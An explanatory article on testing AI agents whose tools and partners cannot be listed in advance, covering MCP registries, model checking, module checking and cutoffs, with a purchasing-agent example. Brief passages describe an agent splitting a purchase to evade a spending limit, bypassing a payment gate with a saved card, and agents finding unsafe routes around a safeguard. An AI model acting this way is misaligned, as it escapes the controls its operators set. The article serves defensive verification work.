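# Designing test environments for AI agents whose interaction partners and tools cannot be fully listed

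## What is an open environment, and why can its partners and tools not be listed?

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a task over many steps and chooses each step based on what happened before. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They act by calling other software and exchanging messages with people and other agents. Before a firm puts an agent to work, developers usually run it in test environments, such as a mock shop with invented customers or a copy of a company database, to predict how it will behave in use.

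That judgement would be fairly easy if the tests contained everything the agent will later meet, but often they cannot. A company's agent may deal with another company's agent that did not exist during testing, or use software that a stranger published last week. Testers therefore build a small set of environments, some typical and some unusual, to represent a setting that nobody can fully describe. They draw on model checking, in which a program searches every possible behaviour of a formal model of a system; on software testing, which offers ways to choose a few tests from very many; and on the newer practice of evaluating language-model agents with simulated users and tools.

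### Agents, tools and environments

A tool is a software function or service that an agent can call. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorts tools by what they let an agent do: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or sending money. Stein also separates narrow-purpose tools, such as one that transfers cryptocurrency, from general-purpose tools, such as a web browser. Keeping the tool list short does not limit the environment if the list includes a general-purpose tool, since an agent whose only tool is a browser can still reach most of the web.

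An interaction partner is a person or another agent whose actions affect the tested agent's run. A tool normally returns a result when the agent calls it, while a partner can also start the exchange, withhold information, or change its offer in response to what the agent does.

The environment is everything the agent interacts with in a run. To define one, a tester must specify which partners and tools it contains, what state they and their data start in, what rules govern their responses, and how much of this the agent can observe. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) treats the environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. At each step, the environment is in a hidden state *s* and the agent takes an action *a*. A transition function *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) gives the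 probability of each next state *s′*, and an observation function *O*(*o* | *s*, *a*) gives the probability that the agent sees *o*. A reward function scores the step. The agent is a policy π(*a* | *h*), which assigns a probability to each next action given the history *h* of the run so far.

The definition has no entry for the starting state, so a tester has to add one. It has no separate entry for partners either. A seller's bargaining strategy is part of *P*, and the lowest price it will accept is part of *s*. Swapping one seller for another therefore changes the environment, even if every tool, file and instruction stays the same. Li and colleagues consider existing environments poorly suited to settings with several agents.

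Computer scientists call a system open when its behaviour depends on inputs from an environment it does not control, and closed when it needs no outside inputs. An agent on its own is open, and nobody can test it alone because, for example, a request it sends to a seller would get no reply. To test it, the tester closes the system by connecting the agent to a model of its environment. The results therefore apply to the agent together with that model. In an open environment, no one fixes the partners and tools in advance, and new ones can enter while the agent is in use.

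### A purchasing agent

Suppose a firm uses an agent to buy supplies. The agent receives a request for 400 boxes of laboratory gloves by Friday. It asks several sellers for offers, bargains with the sellers' own agents, places an order and pays. It always has the firm's ledger, a payment service, a form for requesting a manager's approval, and a search service for further tools. The agent may use the search service during a run and find a parcel tracker or a customs calculator that its testers never saw.

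The agent must never pay an order twice or spend more than 5,000 euros on an order without approval. These are safety properties, requirements that something bad never happens. It must also eventually confirm or cancel every order, which is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens. A finite run can prove a breach of a safety property, for example if the ledger contains two payments for one order, but it can't prove a breach of the liveness property, because the agent might still confirm a pending order tomorrow. Testers can get round this by setting a deadline of, say, 48 hours, which turns the requirement into a safety property, though a stricter one than the firm asked for.

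The requirements also conflict with each other. Suppose the payment service pays the seller but its reply never arrives, so the agent sees only a timeout. Trying again would make the firm pay twice, but doing nothing would leave the order stalled if the payment had failed. The agent has to check the ledger first, and a test can show whether it does.

### Three degrees of ignorance

In the mildest case, the tester knows the interface but not the values. For example, the tester knows that a seller's reply contains a price, a quantity and a delivery date, but not what they will be or when the reply will come. Each added condition multiplies the number of possible combinations. The tester can still describe the whole space of possibilities, and so can test across it with an environment model that may send any permitted reply at any time, or with a systematic selection of values.

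Sometimes the tester knows exactly how each seller behaves but not whether three or three hundred will answer. For any fixed number of sellers, this is again the problem of unknown values. But the number has no upper limit, and a test with up to ten sellers doesn't show what happens with eleven. The tester needs an argument that extends results from small systems to large ones. One such argument establishes a cutoff, which is a number of partners chosen so that if a property holds with that many, it also holds with any larger number.

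The hardest case is when testers do not know what kinds of partners and tools the agent will meet. A seller's agent may follow a strategy that no tester has thought of, or a tool may behave in a way that nobody has modeled. Testers then have no described space to search and no repeated component on which to base an argument about numbers. They can still state an assumption about what newcomers will and will not do, withhold some known partners and tools during development and later test how the agent copes with them, or estimate from past arrivals how often a new kind appears. The results are weaker because they depend on the assumption being true or on future newcomers resembling earlier ones.

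A strict interface can reduce the problem of unknown kinds of partners to one of unknown values. If sellers could send only numbers, for example, any seller would amount to a sequence of numbers. Language-model agents rarely have such an interface, because much of their input is free text.

### How large the set is, and how fast it changes

The main public standard for tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A program called an MCP server offers one or more tools, each with a name, a schema that fixes the form of its inputs and, usually, a description in ordinary language. According to *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026), the program that hosts the agent requests the list of tools from the server and passes it to the language model. The model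 picks a tool and writes the inputs, and the host makes the call and returns the result. The agent's developer doesn't need to have heard of the tool. *C-World* (Xi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this condition in a test system with 5,571 tools. The agent starts without a tool list and has to query a search function, which returns the closest matches.

Published counts of MCP servers differ widely, mostly because they count different things. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, reports 3,510 active servers in the official registry on 30 April 2026 and 18,966 on 28 July. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found 16,548 on 14 July and 24,135 on 22 August, a net gain of about 195 a day. Afsar cautions that two snapshots cannot establish a trend, but Bharti's 120 observations also suggest growth. Searches beyond the registry find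 far more. Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Eco*, collected 78,302 candidate server projects by 23 June 2026. Tang and colleagues extracted 1,328,233 tools from 124,267 distinct servers across 17 marketplaces and sorted the tools into 58,915 capabilities. By their comparison, three well-known benchmarks of agents on real MCP servers contain between 133 and 250 tools, so even the largest could cover at most 250 of those capabilities, less than half of one percent.

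These totals overstate what an agent can use. Afsar drew 400 locally run servers at random and tried each one once, without credentials or repairs. Only 48.8% answered, and 37.5% failed to start. Growth may also be slowing. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) found that the growth of MCP projects on the code-hosting site GitHub peaked in March 2026. Neither finding makes a full list practical, because even a tenth of 1.3 million tools would be far too many to test one by one.

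Existing entries change as well. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 8,900 registry servers with more than one published version and found that 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or network address. About 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. When servers with a single version are included, the changed servers make up about a fifth of the 21,643 in the registry that August. This largely agrees with Bharti's finding that about 12% of entries changed within 30 days and three quarters of those with a long enough record never changed. Neither study could detect changes in what a tool does, because the registry does not store tool definitions. Most benchmarks still assume a fixed set of tools, as *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out. Its example is an online shop that adds an order-cancellation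 tool to its ordering system. Such a tool would give the purchasing agent a new way to meet its liveness requirement.

Some servers are not publicly visible. *MCP-Eco* also contains 9,200 entries from the configuration files in which software projects name the servers they use, and Tounoussi and colleagues could match only 5,975 of them to a server in their own catalogue. Some of the rest may be matching errors. But private, corporate and invite-only registries do exist, and *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) excludes them because no public interface reveals them.

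Agents find each other through a different standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025. An agent publishes a card that describes its abilities and how to reach it. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) describes a process in which a client agent fetches such cards, reads their free text into its language model, chooses a partner and sends it the task. A2A does not define how the client finds the cards, so there is no central list for a tester to copy. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that over 150 organisations supported the standard in April 2026, up from over 50 a year before. The figure comes from the standard's host and counts supporters, not agents. The purchasing agent is close to current practice. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes shopping and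 merchant agents that use A2A for product discovery, pricing and order fulfilment, with a companion protocol to authorise payment.

Reputation ratings may not be a reliable way for testers to narrow the set of possible partners. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a system that records agents and their ratings on public blockchains so that partners can be chosen by reputation. It had more than 170,000 registered agents by 13 May 2026. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% of these agents had a valid registration file and a working address, and 59% to 91% of the reviewers behaved like coordinated fake accounts.

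### Typical and unusual test environments

A tester chooses a representative environment to stand for a common class of deployment situations. For the purchasing agent, it might contain three sellers who reply within the hour, a small discount after some bargaining, and a payment that goes through. A tester chooses an atypical environment because it is rare, extreme or outside expected use, such as one where a seller's agent accepts an offer and later denies it. In *C-World*, Xi and colleagues can create some atypical environments with a layer of software between the agent and its tools that fakes a timeout, corrupts a result or moves a deadline halfway through the task.

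A test set needs both representative and atypical environments. Representative environments alone would rarely include the missing reply that leads to a double payment. Atypical environments alone would favour excessive caution, because an agent that immediately cancelled every order would never pay twice, overspend or leave an order open. Only an ordinary request, which the agent should fill, would show that it is useless.

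Estimates of which kinds of tools are common differ widely. Stein classed 67% of published tools, and 90% of server downloads, as software-related, while Tang and colleagues put only 15% of tools under software development. Different categories probably explain part of the gap, and neither study observed which tools agents call. A test set of familiar tools is also likely to have a larger share of working servers than the registry. When Afsar ran the same probe on 24 hand-picked servers and a random draw, 66.7% of the hand-picked servers answered, compared with 48.8% of the random draw.

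Testers use atypical environments mainly to find failures, and for that purpose they can make the tests as unfair as they like. One run in which the agent pays twice proves that it can make this mistake, however contrived the seller. Assurance, by contrast, is a claim about runs that nobody has watched. It needs a reason to expect test results to hold in the deployment context, meaning the environments the agent will meet in use and how often it will meet each one. That reason could be a proof that covers everything the environment can do, or a sample that matches those frequencies.

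Suppose the purchasing agent fails in one of 90 representative environments and in five of ten atypical ones. The overall failure rate is 6%, but the agent fails in about 1% of the representative environments and 50% of the atypical ones. The five failures are worth fixing however rarely such conditions occur. The firm can estimate how often to expect trouble only from the 90 representative environments, and only if they resemble the orders it really places.

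## Can one environment that permits everything stand for all the others?

Model checking is a way to cover everything an environment can do. A tester describes a system as a set of states and the steps between them, then writes the requirement in a temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "at every point, the ledger shows at most one payment for this order". A program called a model checker visits every state the system can reach. If some run breaks the requirement, the checker outputs that run as a counterexample. If the search ends without finding one, the requirement holds on every run of the model, including runs no tester would have thought to try.

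The search needs a closed system, because the checker has to know what can happen next in each state. If the tester's model of the sellers is too narrow, the search will miss failures. One remedy is to let the sellers send anything the interface allows, at any moment, instead of describing how they behave. This is the most general environment. If this works, the tester needs one environment instead of thousands.

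### Closing a program automatically

Colby, Godefroid and Jagadeesan (1998), in *Automatically Closing Open Reactive Programs*, worked out how to do this for ordinary C programs. Their most general environment can supply any possible value whenever the program takes an input, and it accepts any output. The values it supplies need not fit the outputs it has received, so a seller in such an environment may answer a small order with the price of a huge one.

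The obvious method is to write this environment as an extra program and let the checker try every value. But a single 32-bit number would give the checker more than four billion branches at one step. Colby and colleagues instead remove the inputs from the program and keep only their possible effects on what it does next. One of their examples is a procedure that receives a number *x*, works out once whether *x* is even or odd, and then sends ten messages that all say "even" or all say "odd". The algorithm treats it like this:

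1. It takes two diagrams of the procedure. One shows which statement can follow which, and the other shows which statements use a value that an earlier statement has set.
2. It finds every statement that uses a value from the environment, directly or through other variables. Here these are the calculation of the remainder when *x* is divided by two, and the test of that remainder. The message counter does not depend on *x*.
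3. It keeps the start, the end, all calls to other procedures (sending a message is one), and every assignment or test that does not depend on the environment. It drops the rest.
4. It reconnects what is left. From each kept statement, it looks for the next kept statements that the program could reach by passing only through dropped ones. If there is just one, it links the two directly. If there are several, it inserts a toss, an instruction to pick any of them. In the example, each pass through the loop now has a toss between sending "even" and sending "odd".
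5. It deletes *x* from the procedure's inputs and from every call to the procedure.

The result runs by itself, and a tool called VeriSoft can execute it repeatedly, trying each outcome of each toss. The transformation takes time roughly proportional to the size of the two diagrams.

It can also be imprecise. The original procedure can send only two sequences, but the closed version makes a fresh toss for every message and can send any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Another procedure in the paper halves *x* between messages, so its messages spell out the last ten binary digits of *x* and can form all 1,024 sequences. The algorithm turns both procedures into the same closed program, which is exact for the second procedure but allows 1,022 sequences that the original cannot send.

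The transformation preserves only some requirements. Colby and colleagues prove that the closed program keeps every deadlock, a state in which all processes are stuck. It also keeps every assertion failure, where a condition written into the code is violated, as long as the condition does not depend on values from the environment. The guarantee does not cover the purchasing agent's limit of 5,000 euros, because the price comes from a seller and the algorithm would delete it. The firm would have to model prices by hand and let the algorithm close the rest.

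The method's inventors intended it to be used in this mixed way. They tried it on call-processing software from a Lucent Technologies telephone switch, which had about ten families of processes, each with between 30,000 and several hundred thousand lines of code. They wrote a few outside events by hand and closed everything else automatically. So the method can handle large programs, but they were still analyzing the closed software when they published, and they report no faults from it.

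### Why a proof carries over and an alarm may not

Let *A* be the agent, *E* any real environment that keeps to the interface, and *G* the most general environment. Write Runs(*A* ∥ *E*) for the set of runs that the agent can have in *E*. At every step of such a run, *E* gives some input that the interface allows. *G* may give the same input at the same point, so it can reproduce the whole run. Therefore

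Runs(*A* ∥ *E*) ⊆ Runs(*A* ∥ *G*).

A requirement that holds on every run in the larger set also holds on every run in the smaller one, so the tester does not need to know which *E* the agent will meet, or whether anyone has built it yet. Logicians call such a method sound, meaning that a pass on the model is never a mistake.

The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a failing run in the larger set may not occur in any real environment. A failure that occurs in none is a false alarm. The closing algorithm can add other false alarms, such as a run in which the example procedure mixes "even" and "odd".

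The most general environment works less well for checking liveness requirements than safety requirements. It may never reply, so an agent that waits for an answer without a deadline may never confirm or cancel its order. The checker will report this failure even if every real seller answers within a day.

### A double payment, worked by hand

The purchasing agent's payment step is small enough to check on paper. Suppose the agent has four states. It is in Ready when it is about to send a payment request, Waiting once it has sent one, Paid once it has confirmed the order, and Cancelled once it has given up. From Waiting, the reply "paid" moves it to Paid, "declined" moves it to Cancelled, and a timeout sends it back to Ready to try again.

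The payment service is the environment. For each request, it either takes the money or does not, and the agent then sees "paid", "declined" or a timeout. The most general version allows every combination, so it has six possible moves, including taking the money and reporting "declined". A state of the whole system consists of the agent's state and the number of payments in the ledger. The system can reach all eight states with zero or one payment. The checker stops when the ledger shows two payments, and the shortest route there has four steps.

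| Step | Event | Agent's state afterwards | Payments in ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Ready | 0 |
| 1 | The agent sends a payment request | Waiting | 0 |
| 2 | The service takes the money, but its reply never arrives | Ready | 1 |
| 3 | The agent sends the request again | Waiting | 1 |
| 4 | The service takes the money again and replies "paid" | Paid | 2 |

This failure is realistic. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a study of duplicate actions by language-model agents, includes a test condition in which the agent receives an explicit warning that an action may have taken effect despite a timeout.

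Suppose the firm adds a fifth state, Checking. After a timeout, the agent queries the ledger for the number of payments on the order, and pays again unless the result is 1 or more. The interface specifies only that the result is an integer. The checker finds another double payment, in which the service takes the money, its reply gets lost, the ledger returns −1, and the agent pays again. This is a false alarm, because no real ledger would report −1 payments. The tester could remove it by restricting the environment to results of zero or more, but the proof would then depend on that assumption.

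The checker would also report a nearly identical run in which the ledger returns 0 although the money has gone. This run is plausible because some real systems lag. According to one tool description in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, a new social media post can take up to three minutes to appear in the list of posts. If the ledger were that slow, an agent that checked it immediately would pay twice. Nothing in the model separates the impossible −1 from the plausible 0, so someone who knows real ledgers has to decide which answers to rule out.

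The checker would miss another double payment. In this model, the service takes the money before the agent moves on, or not at all. A real service might take it later, after the agent has checked the ledger and correctly found nothing, and a retry would then cause a second payment. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a similar small window in which overlapping attempts can duplicate an action even if the agent checks before each retry. The soundness argument covers only environments whose moves appear in the model, and this model leaves out late charges.

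### When an environment offers fewer choices

The requirements so far concern single runs, but a requirement can also concern which choices remain available. For example, the firm might require that, at every point of every run, some continuation leads to payment.

Suppose an agent submits an order for more than 5,000 euros to a manager, who can approve or reject it. Approval leads to payment, and after a rejection the agent revises the order and submits it again. In the most general environment, the manager can always choose either option, so payment can be reached from every point and the requirement holds. A manager who rejects everything makes only moves that the most general environment also allows, but with this manager payment is unreachable from the start.

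Kupferman and Vardi's *Module Checking* (1996) illustrates the problem with a drinks machine whose customers choose between tea and coffee. Model checkers at the time would report that the machine could always eventually serve tea, although it never will if every customer picks coffee. The paper proposes a stricter check, which represents all the possible runs as an infinite tree that branches wherever the system or the environment has a choice. An environment may cut off branches at its own choices, as long as it leaves at least one at each. The system passes if the requirement holds in every tree that such cuts can produce.

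An environment can also cut different branches each time the same choice comes up (Ferrante, Murano and Parente, 2008, *Enriched μ-Calculi Module Checking*). For example, a manager might approve only the first three orders. One recurring choice is therefore enough to produce infinitely many trees.

Cutting branches from the tree only removes runs. If a requirement must hold on all runs, the full tree is therefore the hardest case, and a system that passes with it will pass in every other environment. Kupferman and Vardi, in *Module Checking Revisited* (1997), call the environment that leaves the tree whole the maximal environment, and confirm that checking it is enough for requirements of this type. But if a requirement says that some run must exist, cutting a branch may remove the only such run, so a system that passes with the full tree may still fail in another environment.

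If the firm requires that the agent can always hand an order over to a person, a test in which every colleague is available and every form works is weak evidence that it can. The test set also needs environments where some options are unavailable, such as one where a manager never answers or a search service finds nothing.

Considering every possible restriction can take much more computing time. The table compares the worst cases, using results from Kupferman and Vardi and the summary in *On Module Checking and Strategies* (Jamroga and Murano, 2014). LTL is a logic for properties of single runs. CTL can express that some continuation exists, and CTL* combines the two more freely. PSPACE means the memory needed grows polynomially, EXPTIME means the time can grow exponentially, and 2EXPTIME means it can grow as an exponential of an exponential. "Complete" means the problem is among the hardest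 in its class.

| Type of requirement | Most general environment only | Every restriction of it |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| CTL | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete |
| CTL* | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| "Payment always stays within reach" (a CTL formula) | Linear time | Linear time |

These results usually aren't as bad as they look, because the exponential growth comes from the length of the requirement, and most requirements are short. According to the table of results in *Module Checking of Pushdown Multi-Agent Systems* (Bozzelli, Murano and Peron, 2020), module checking for CTL and CTL* takes time polynomial in the size of the system if the requirement stays fixed. However, Kupferman and Vardi show that the time also grows exponentially with the size of the system if the environment cannot see part of the system's state, because the environment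 must then make the same choice in all the states that look alike to it. This exception matters for agents that deal with strangers, such as a seller who cannot see the firm's budget. Hidden information makes no difference for requirements on all runs.

Jamroga and Murano also showed that module checking is not a special case of a less computationally demanding, game-based method for checking what a group of players can force to happen, as was commonly believed. In module checking, the environment keeps the same restrictions for the whole run and may leave several options open. The standard game logic cannot express either feature. A purchasing partner with a fixed policy, such as a manager who rejects all orders, is an environment that keeps the same restrictions throughout.

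### Why language-model agents resist the method

When an agent runs on a language model, every reply from a tool or partner goes into the context, the text that the model reads before each choice. Every choice after the first reply therefore depends on a value from the environment, so the closing algorithm would replace it with a toss. The closed agent could take any available action at any time. The result would still be sound, but it would be the same for every language model, good or bad.

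A tester could keep more detail by grouping inputs that the agent treats alike, but Colby and colleagues note that, even for ordinary programs, no algorithm can find the exact groups in every case. With language models, inputs that a person would group together can have different effects. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) studied what agents do after a tool call times out. In some tests, the agent was supposed to reuse an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. When the agent also saw an extra key described as "Alternative key string", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions. When the description was "Candidate recovery key", it did so in only 10 of 40, although the tool's rules had not changed. Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, were right all 40 times. There were only four tasks, all synthetic,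 but they are enough to show that a grouping that is valid for one model can fail for another.

*RetryBench* also contains a small version of the most general environment. Liu and colleagues replay each decision the agent makes after a timeout in every hidden situation that fits what the agent saw, and count the duplicated and missing actions in each. This is feasible because few hidden situations are possible at a single decision, but the possibilities multiply over a long run.

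Long histories add to the difficulty because the agent's next action can depend on its entire context, as *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) models it. In the four-state example, many histories lead to the same state, so eight states cover runs of any length. But a language-model agent that receives one of just three replies at each of 20 steps can end up with any of 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) different contexts, with no guarantee that it will treat any two of them alike.

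The same context can also lead to different actions, because language models usually sample their words from a probability distribution. *ProbGuard* (2025) therefore models an agent and its environment as a system with random transitions. A checker could ignore the probabilities and consider every possible action, but then one very unlikely mistake is enough to violate the requirement. It could instead calculate the probability of a violation, but it would then need the model's probabilities in every context the agent might reach.

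*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) gets around some of these problems by removing the history. Its tool describes each state of a task in words, asks the language model for an action, and adds to a model of the task only the states that action can lead to. It then passes the finished model to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. This verifies the decisions of a particular language model, but only if each decision depends on the current state alone and the tester already has a complete model of the environment, and neither condition holds for the purchasing agent.

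Most other methods have similar limits. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour. Fifteen of the methods work before the agent acts, and most of these need a finite map of the workflow. Methods that check actions during a run don't need the map, but their guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches.

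### Treating the model as a component that may do anything

The closed agent made entirely of tosses is still useful for checking the ordinary software around the language model. That software consists of the harness (which passes calls and results back and forth), the permission rules, and the firm's own tools. The tester can treat the language model as a component that may call any available tool, with any inputs, at any time, rather than trying to predict it. A tester can often model the surrounding software with a manageable number of states. A proof about that software holds for every language model the firm might install and for every seller, however persuasive its messages.

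The firm could put a small program, called a payment gate, between the purchasing agent and the payment service. The gate adds an idempotency key to each request. If the service honours such keys, it makes at most one payment per key, however often the agent retries. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* calculates the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time window. If a gate recalculated this key for every request, an unconstrained model could change the key by rewording the payment note or waiting for the next time window, and the firm would pay twice. The gate can prevent this by making the key from the order number alone.

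The gate can also enforce the 5,000-euro limit by comparing each amount with the limit and reading approvals directly from the manager's form. Nothing the model or a seller writes can then count as approval, and the requirement holds on every run. But the model could split a 9,000-euro purchase into two orders of 4,500 euros, and the checker would not flag them because the firm wrote its rule for single orders. Turning an intention into a formal requirement is generally error-prone. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, language models translated plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language with the correct meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time.

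The proof also requires the gate to be the only route to the firm's money. If the agent has a web browser and a saved bank card, it can bypass the gate by paying on a seller's website. If a tool that the agent finds during a run can reach the account only through the gate, the proof holds whatever the tool does, even if no tester imagined such a tool. But the proof still covers only a fixed number of sellers and open orders.

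An unconstrained component may also do nothing, so the liveness requirement fails unless the gate itself cancels orders that pass the 48-hour deadline. The method also cannot show that the agent buys the right gloves at a fair price, because a component that may do anything may pick the worst offer. The checker will produce a counterexample, but the counterexample does not show how often the real model would behave that way.

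Blocking bad actions doesn't make an agent useful either. In an experiment described by Dantas and colleagues, a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents handling customer transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and the review rates most of the field's evidence as very weak. But for any requirement that depends on the model's judgement, the tester has to run the actual model, which is possible in only a limited number of particular environments.

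## How many partners must a test include?

The proof about the payment gate covers a fixed number of sellers and open orders, but three sellers may answer one request and thirty the next. Model checking can handle each number separately, but without a cutoff the tester would have to keep checking larger numbers forever.

### Copies of one template

Suppose every seller runs the same program, called a template *T*. It has a finite set of states with one starting state, a set of actions, and rules for which actions each state allows and where each action leads. *T*(*n*) is the system made of *n* copies of *T*, so a single template defines an infinite family of systems.

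A requirement for the whole family can't mention seller 7, because some systems have only three sellers. It has to speak of "every seller" or "every two different sellers". Let *k* be the number of sellers it names in this way. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, define a number *c* ≥ *k* as a cutoff for a requirement ψ if

*T*(*c*) ⊨ ψ ⇔ *T*(*n*) ⊨ ψ for every *n* ≥ *c*,

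where ⊨ means "satisfies". Read from right to left, this is trivial, because *c* is one of the values of *n*. The useful direction is from left to right: a pass at *c* carries over to every larger size. Sizes below *c* still need their own checks.

For one restricted class of systems, Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove that the cutoff is simply *k*. Agents in this class move one at a time, except for certain joint actions that all of them must take together. The proof goes like this:

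1. The copies are interchangeable, so a requirement that holds for copies 1 to *k* holds for any other choice of *k* copies.
2. Take a run with *n* copies and delete the separate moves of all but the first *k*. The result is a possible run of *T*(*k*), because no copy needs another one's separate moves in order to act.
3. Take a run with *k* copies and add *n* − *k* more. Let each extra copy repeat every move of copy 1 straight after it. The extra copies are then ready for a joint action whenever copy 1 is, so they never hold anyone up.
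4. Copies 1 to *k* can therefore have the same histories in both systems, apart from pauses while other copies move. If ψ ignores such pauses, it gets the same answer at every size from *k* upwards.

Step 4 explains why their logic has no operator for "at the next step". Their example is a row of robots, each on its own track, where every robot must move once before any can move again. With two robots, robot 1 can make its second move on the fourth step at the earliest, after two first moves and a joint action that starts the new round. With three robots, the earliest is the fifth step. The statement "after four steps, robot 1 has not moved twice" is therefore false for two robots and true for three, even though it is only about robot 1. A formula with enough "next" operators can therefore be used to count the agents. Allowing the operator makes the general problem undecidable, which means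 no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

In the experiment, each robot had a sensor that could be wrong by one position, and it had to stop inside a goal region. The requirement was that a robot that has stopped always knows that every other robot is in the goal region. "Knows" here means that this is true in every reachable situation in which the robot's own state is the same. The requirement names two robots, so the cutoff is two. An ordinary model checker had to deal with each size separately:

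| Robots | States | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 201 | Under 0.1 seconds | 9 MB |
| 30 | 1.26 × 10²⁷ | 18 seconds | 46 MB |
| 60 | 3.59 × 10⁵⁷ | 868 seconds | 65 GB |
| 90 | Unknown | Unfinished after an hour | Unknown |

The two-robot check proves the requirement for any number of robots, which even a successful run with 90 would not have done.

These robots barely interact. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2014), in *Cutoff Techniques in the Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, add an environment that can act together with one agent at a time, as a payment desk does when it serves one seller. The cutoff becomes the larger of 2 and *k*, provided that the environment can match every shared action the template may take. Without that condition, there may be no cutoff. They give an example with three agent states and two environment states, in which a formula can be used to count how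 many times the system goes round a loop, and therefore how many agents it contains.

### Partners who come and go

In *T*(*n*), there can be any number of agents, but that number stays fixed throughout a run. In a real market, a seller can arrive after bargaining has begun or leave before it ends. Belardinelli, Grossi and Lomuscio (2015), in *Finite Abstractions for the Verification of Epistemic Properties in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, showed that some systems of this kind have a finite model that a checker can search instead. Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, later built a working tool. In their model, a new agent may join in its starting state at any moment, and any agent may leave. Each run has finitely many agents, with no upper limit.

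Checking open systems is undecidable in general, because a crowd of agents can serve as a computer's memory. The number of agents in state A is the value of counter A, and the environment follows a program. To add one to the counter, the environment acts together with an idle agent, which moves to state A. An agent that leaves lowers the counter without warning. The result is a lossy counter machine, a simple computer whose counters can drop at any time. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can decide whether such a machine will always halt from every starting point. A checker that worked for all open systems could decide this, so no such checker exists.

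The problem becomes decidable for systems that Kouvaros and colleagues call collective. In these, an agent's next state may depend on which actions the agents take, but not on how many agents take each one. If two sellers quote and one waits, only the set {quote, wait} matters, and three hundred sellers could produce the same set.

To check a collective system, the method adds two states to the template, one for agents waiting to join and one for agents that have departed. Every copy starts as waiting. A "join" action moves a copy to its ordinary starting state, and a "leave" action moves it permanently to the departed state. This turns the open system into one with a fixed number of copies. Any open run that breaks the requirement involves a finite number *n* of agents, so *n* copies of the new template can replay it. Conversely, any failing run of the copies corresponds to an open run.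 An existing procedure can then decide whether the requirement holds for every *n*.

Collective systems can't represent taking turns, because that requires one particular agent to go ahead while the others hold back. A second class, called interleaved, allows only one kind of action at a time, taken by a single agent, by one agent with the environment, or by everyone together. Checking interleaved systems is still undecidable, so the procedure sometimes gives no answer:

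1. Add the waiting and departed states, and try the existing methods for an arbitrary fixed number of agents. If they give an answer, stop.
2. Otherwise, look for a cutoff *c* for the original template, in which nobody joins or leaves.
3. Check that newcomers can't disturb the system. An agent in its starting state must be able to take only the actions that everyone takes together. Each of these actions must also be available in exactly one other state and lead to the same place from both. A newcomer then waits for the next joint action and falls into line with the rest.
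4. If this holds, *c* is also a cutoff for the system with joining and leaving, so check every size up to *c*. If it doesn't, or if step 2 found no cutoff, report no result.

Any answer the procedure does give is correct.

### A train that leaves inside the tunnel

Kouvaros and colleagues illustrate the interleaved class with trains that share a tunnel. Each train is outside the tunnel, entering it or in it. A controller shows a green or red light, and a train may approach only on green. The light turns red when a train enters and green again when it exits.

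The checker confirmed two safety properties for any number of trains, even if they join and leave. Two trains are never in the tunnel together, and the light is never green while a train is inside. The third requirement was a liveness property, that a red light always eventually turns green. It fails in the following run:

1. Train A joins and approaches on green.
2. It enters the tunnel, and the light turns red.
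3. It leaves the system while still in the tunnel.
4. Only an exit can turn the light green, and no train remains in the tunnel to make one. Train B waits outside for ever.

In the published template, a train may also wait in the tunnel forever, which would violate the requirement even if no train departed. A tester could rule this out by assuming that every train that stays in the system eventually exits, but the run above would still be possible.

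A seller can do the same to the purchasing agent. Suppose the agent reserves an order for one seller and waits for it to accept or decline. If the seller's service shuts down before it replies, the agent never confirms or cancels the order. Testing with a hundred reliable sellers would not reveal this failure, but testing with one seller that disappears at each stage of the exchange in turn would.

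The train model has 45 reachable states, and building it took 0.0023 seconds and 31 MB of memory. Kouvaros and colleagues' second experiment used a collective system of robots on a track of length four, with the same kind of faulty sensor. This model had 1.49 million reachable states and took 30 seconds and 199 MB. All three requirements held: a robot that reaches the goal region stays there while it is in the system, a robot that has halted is in the goal region, and every robot always knows that no robot can enter the forbidden region. Both examples are small, and the research group's software page, *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems*, describes the tool as experimental.

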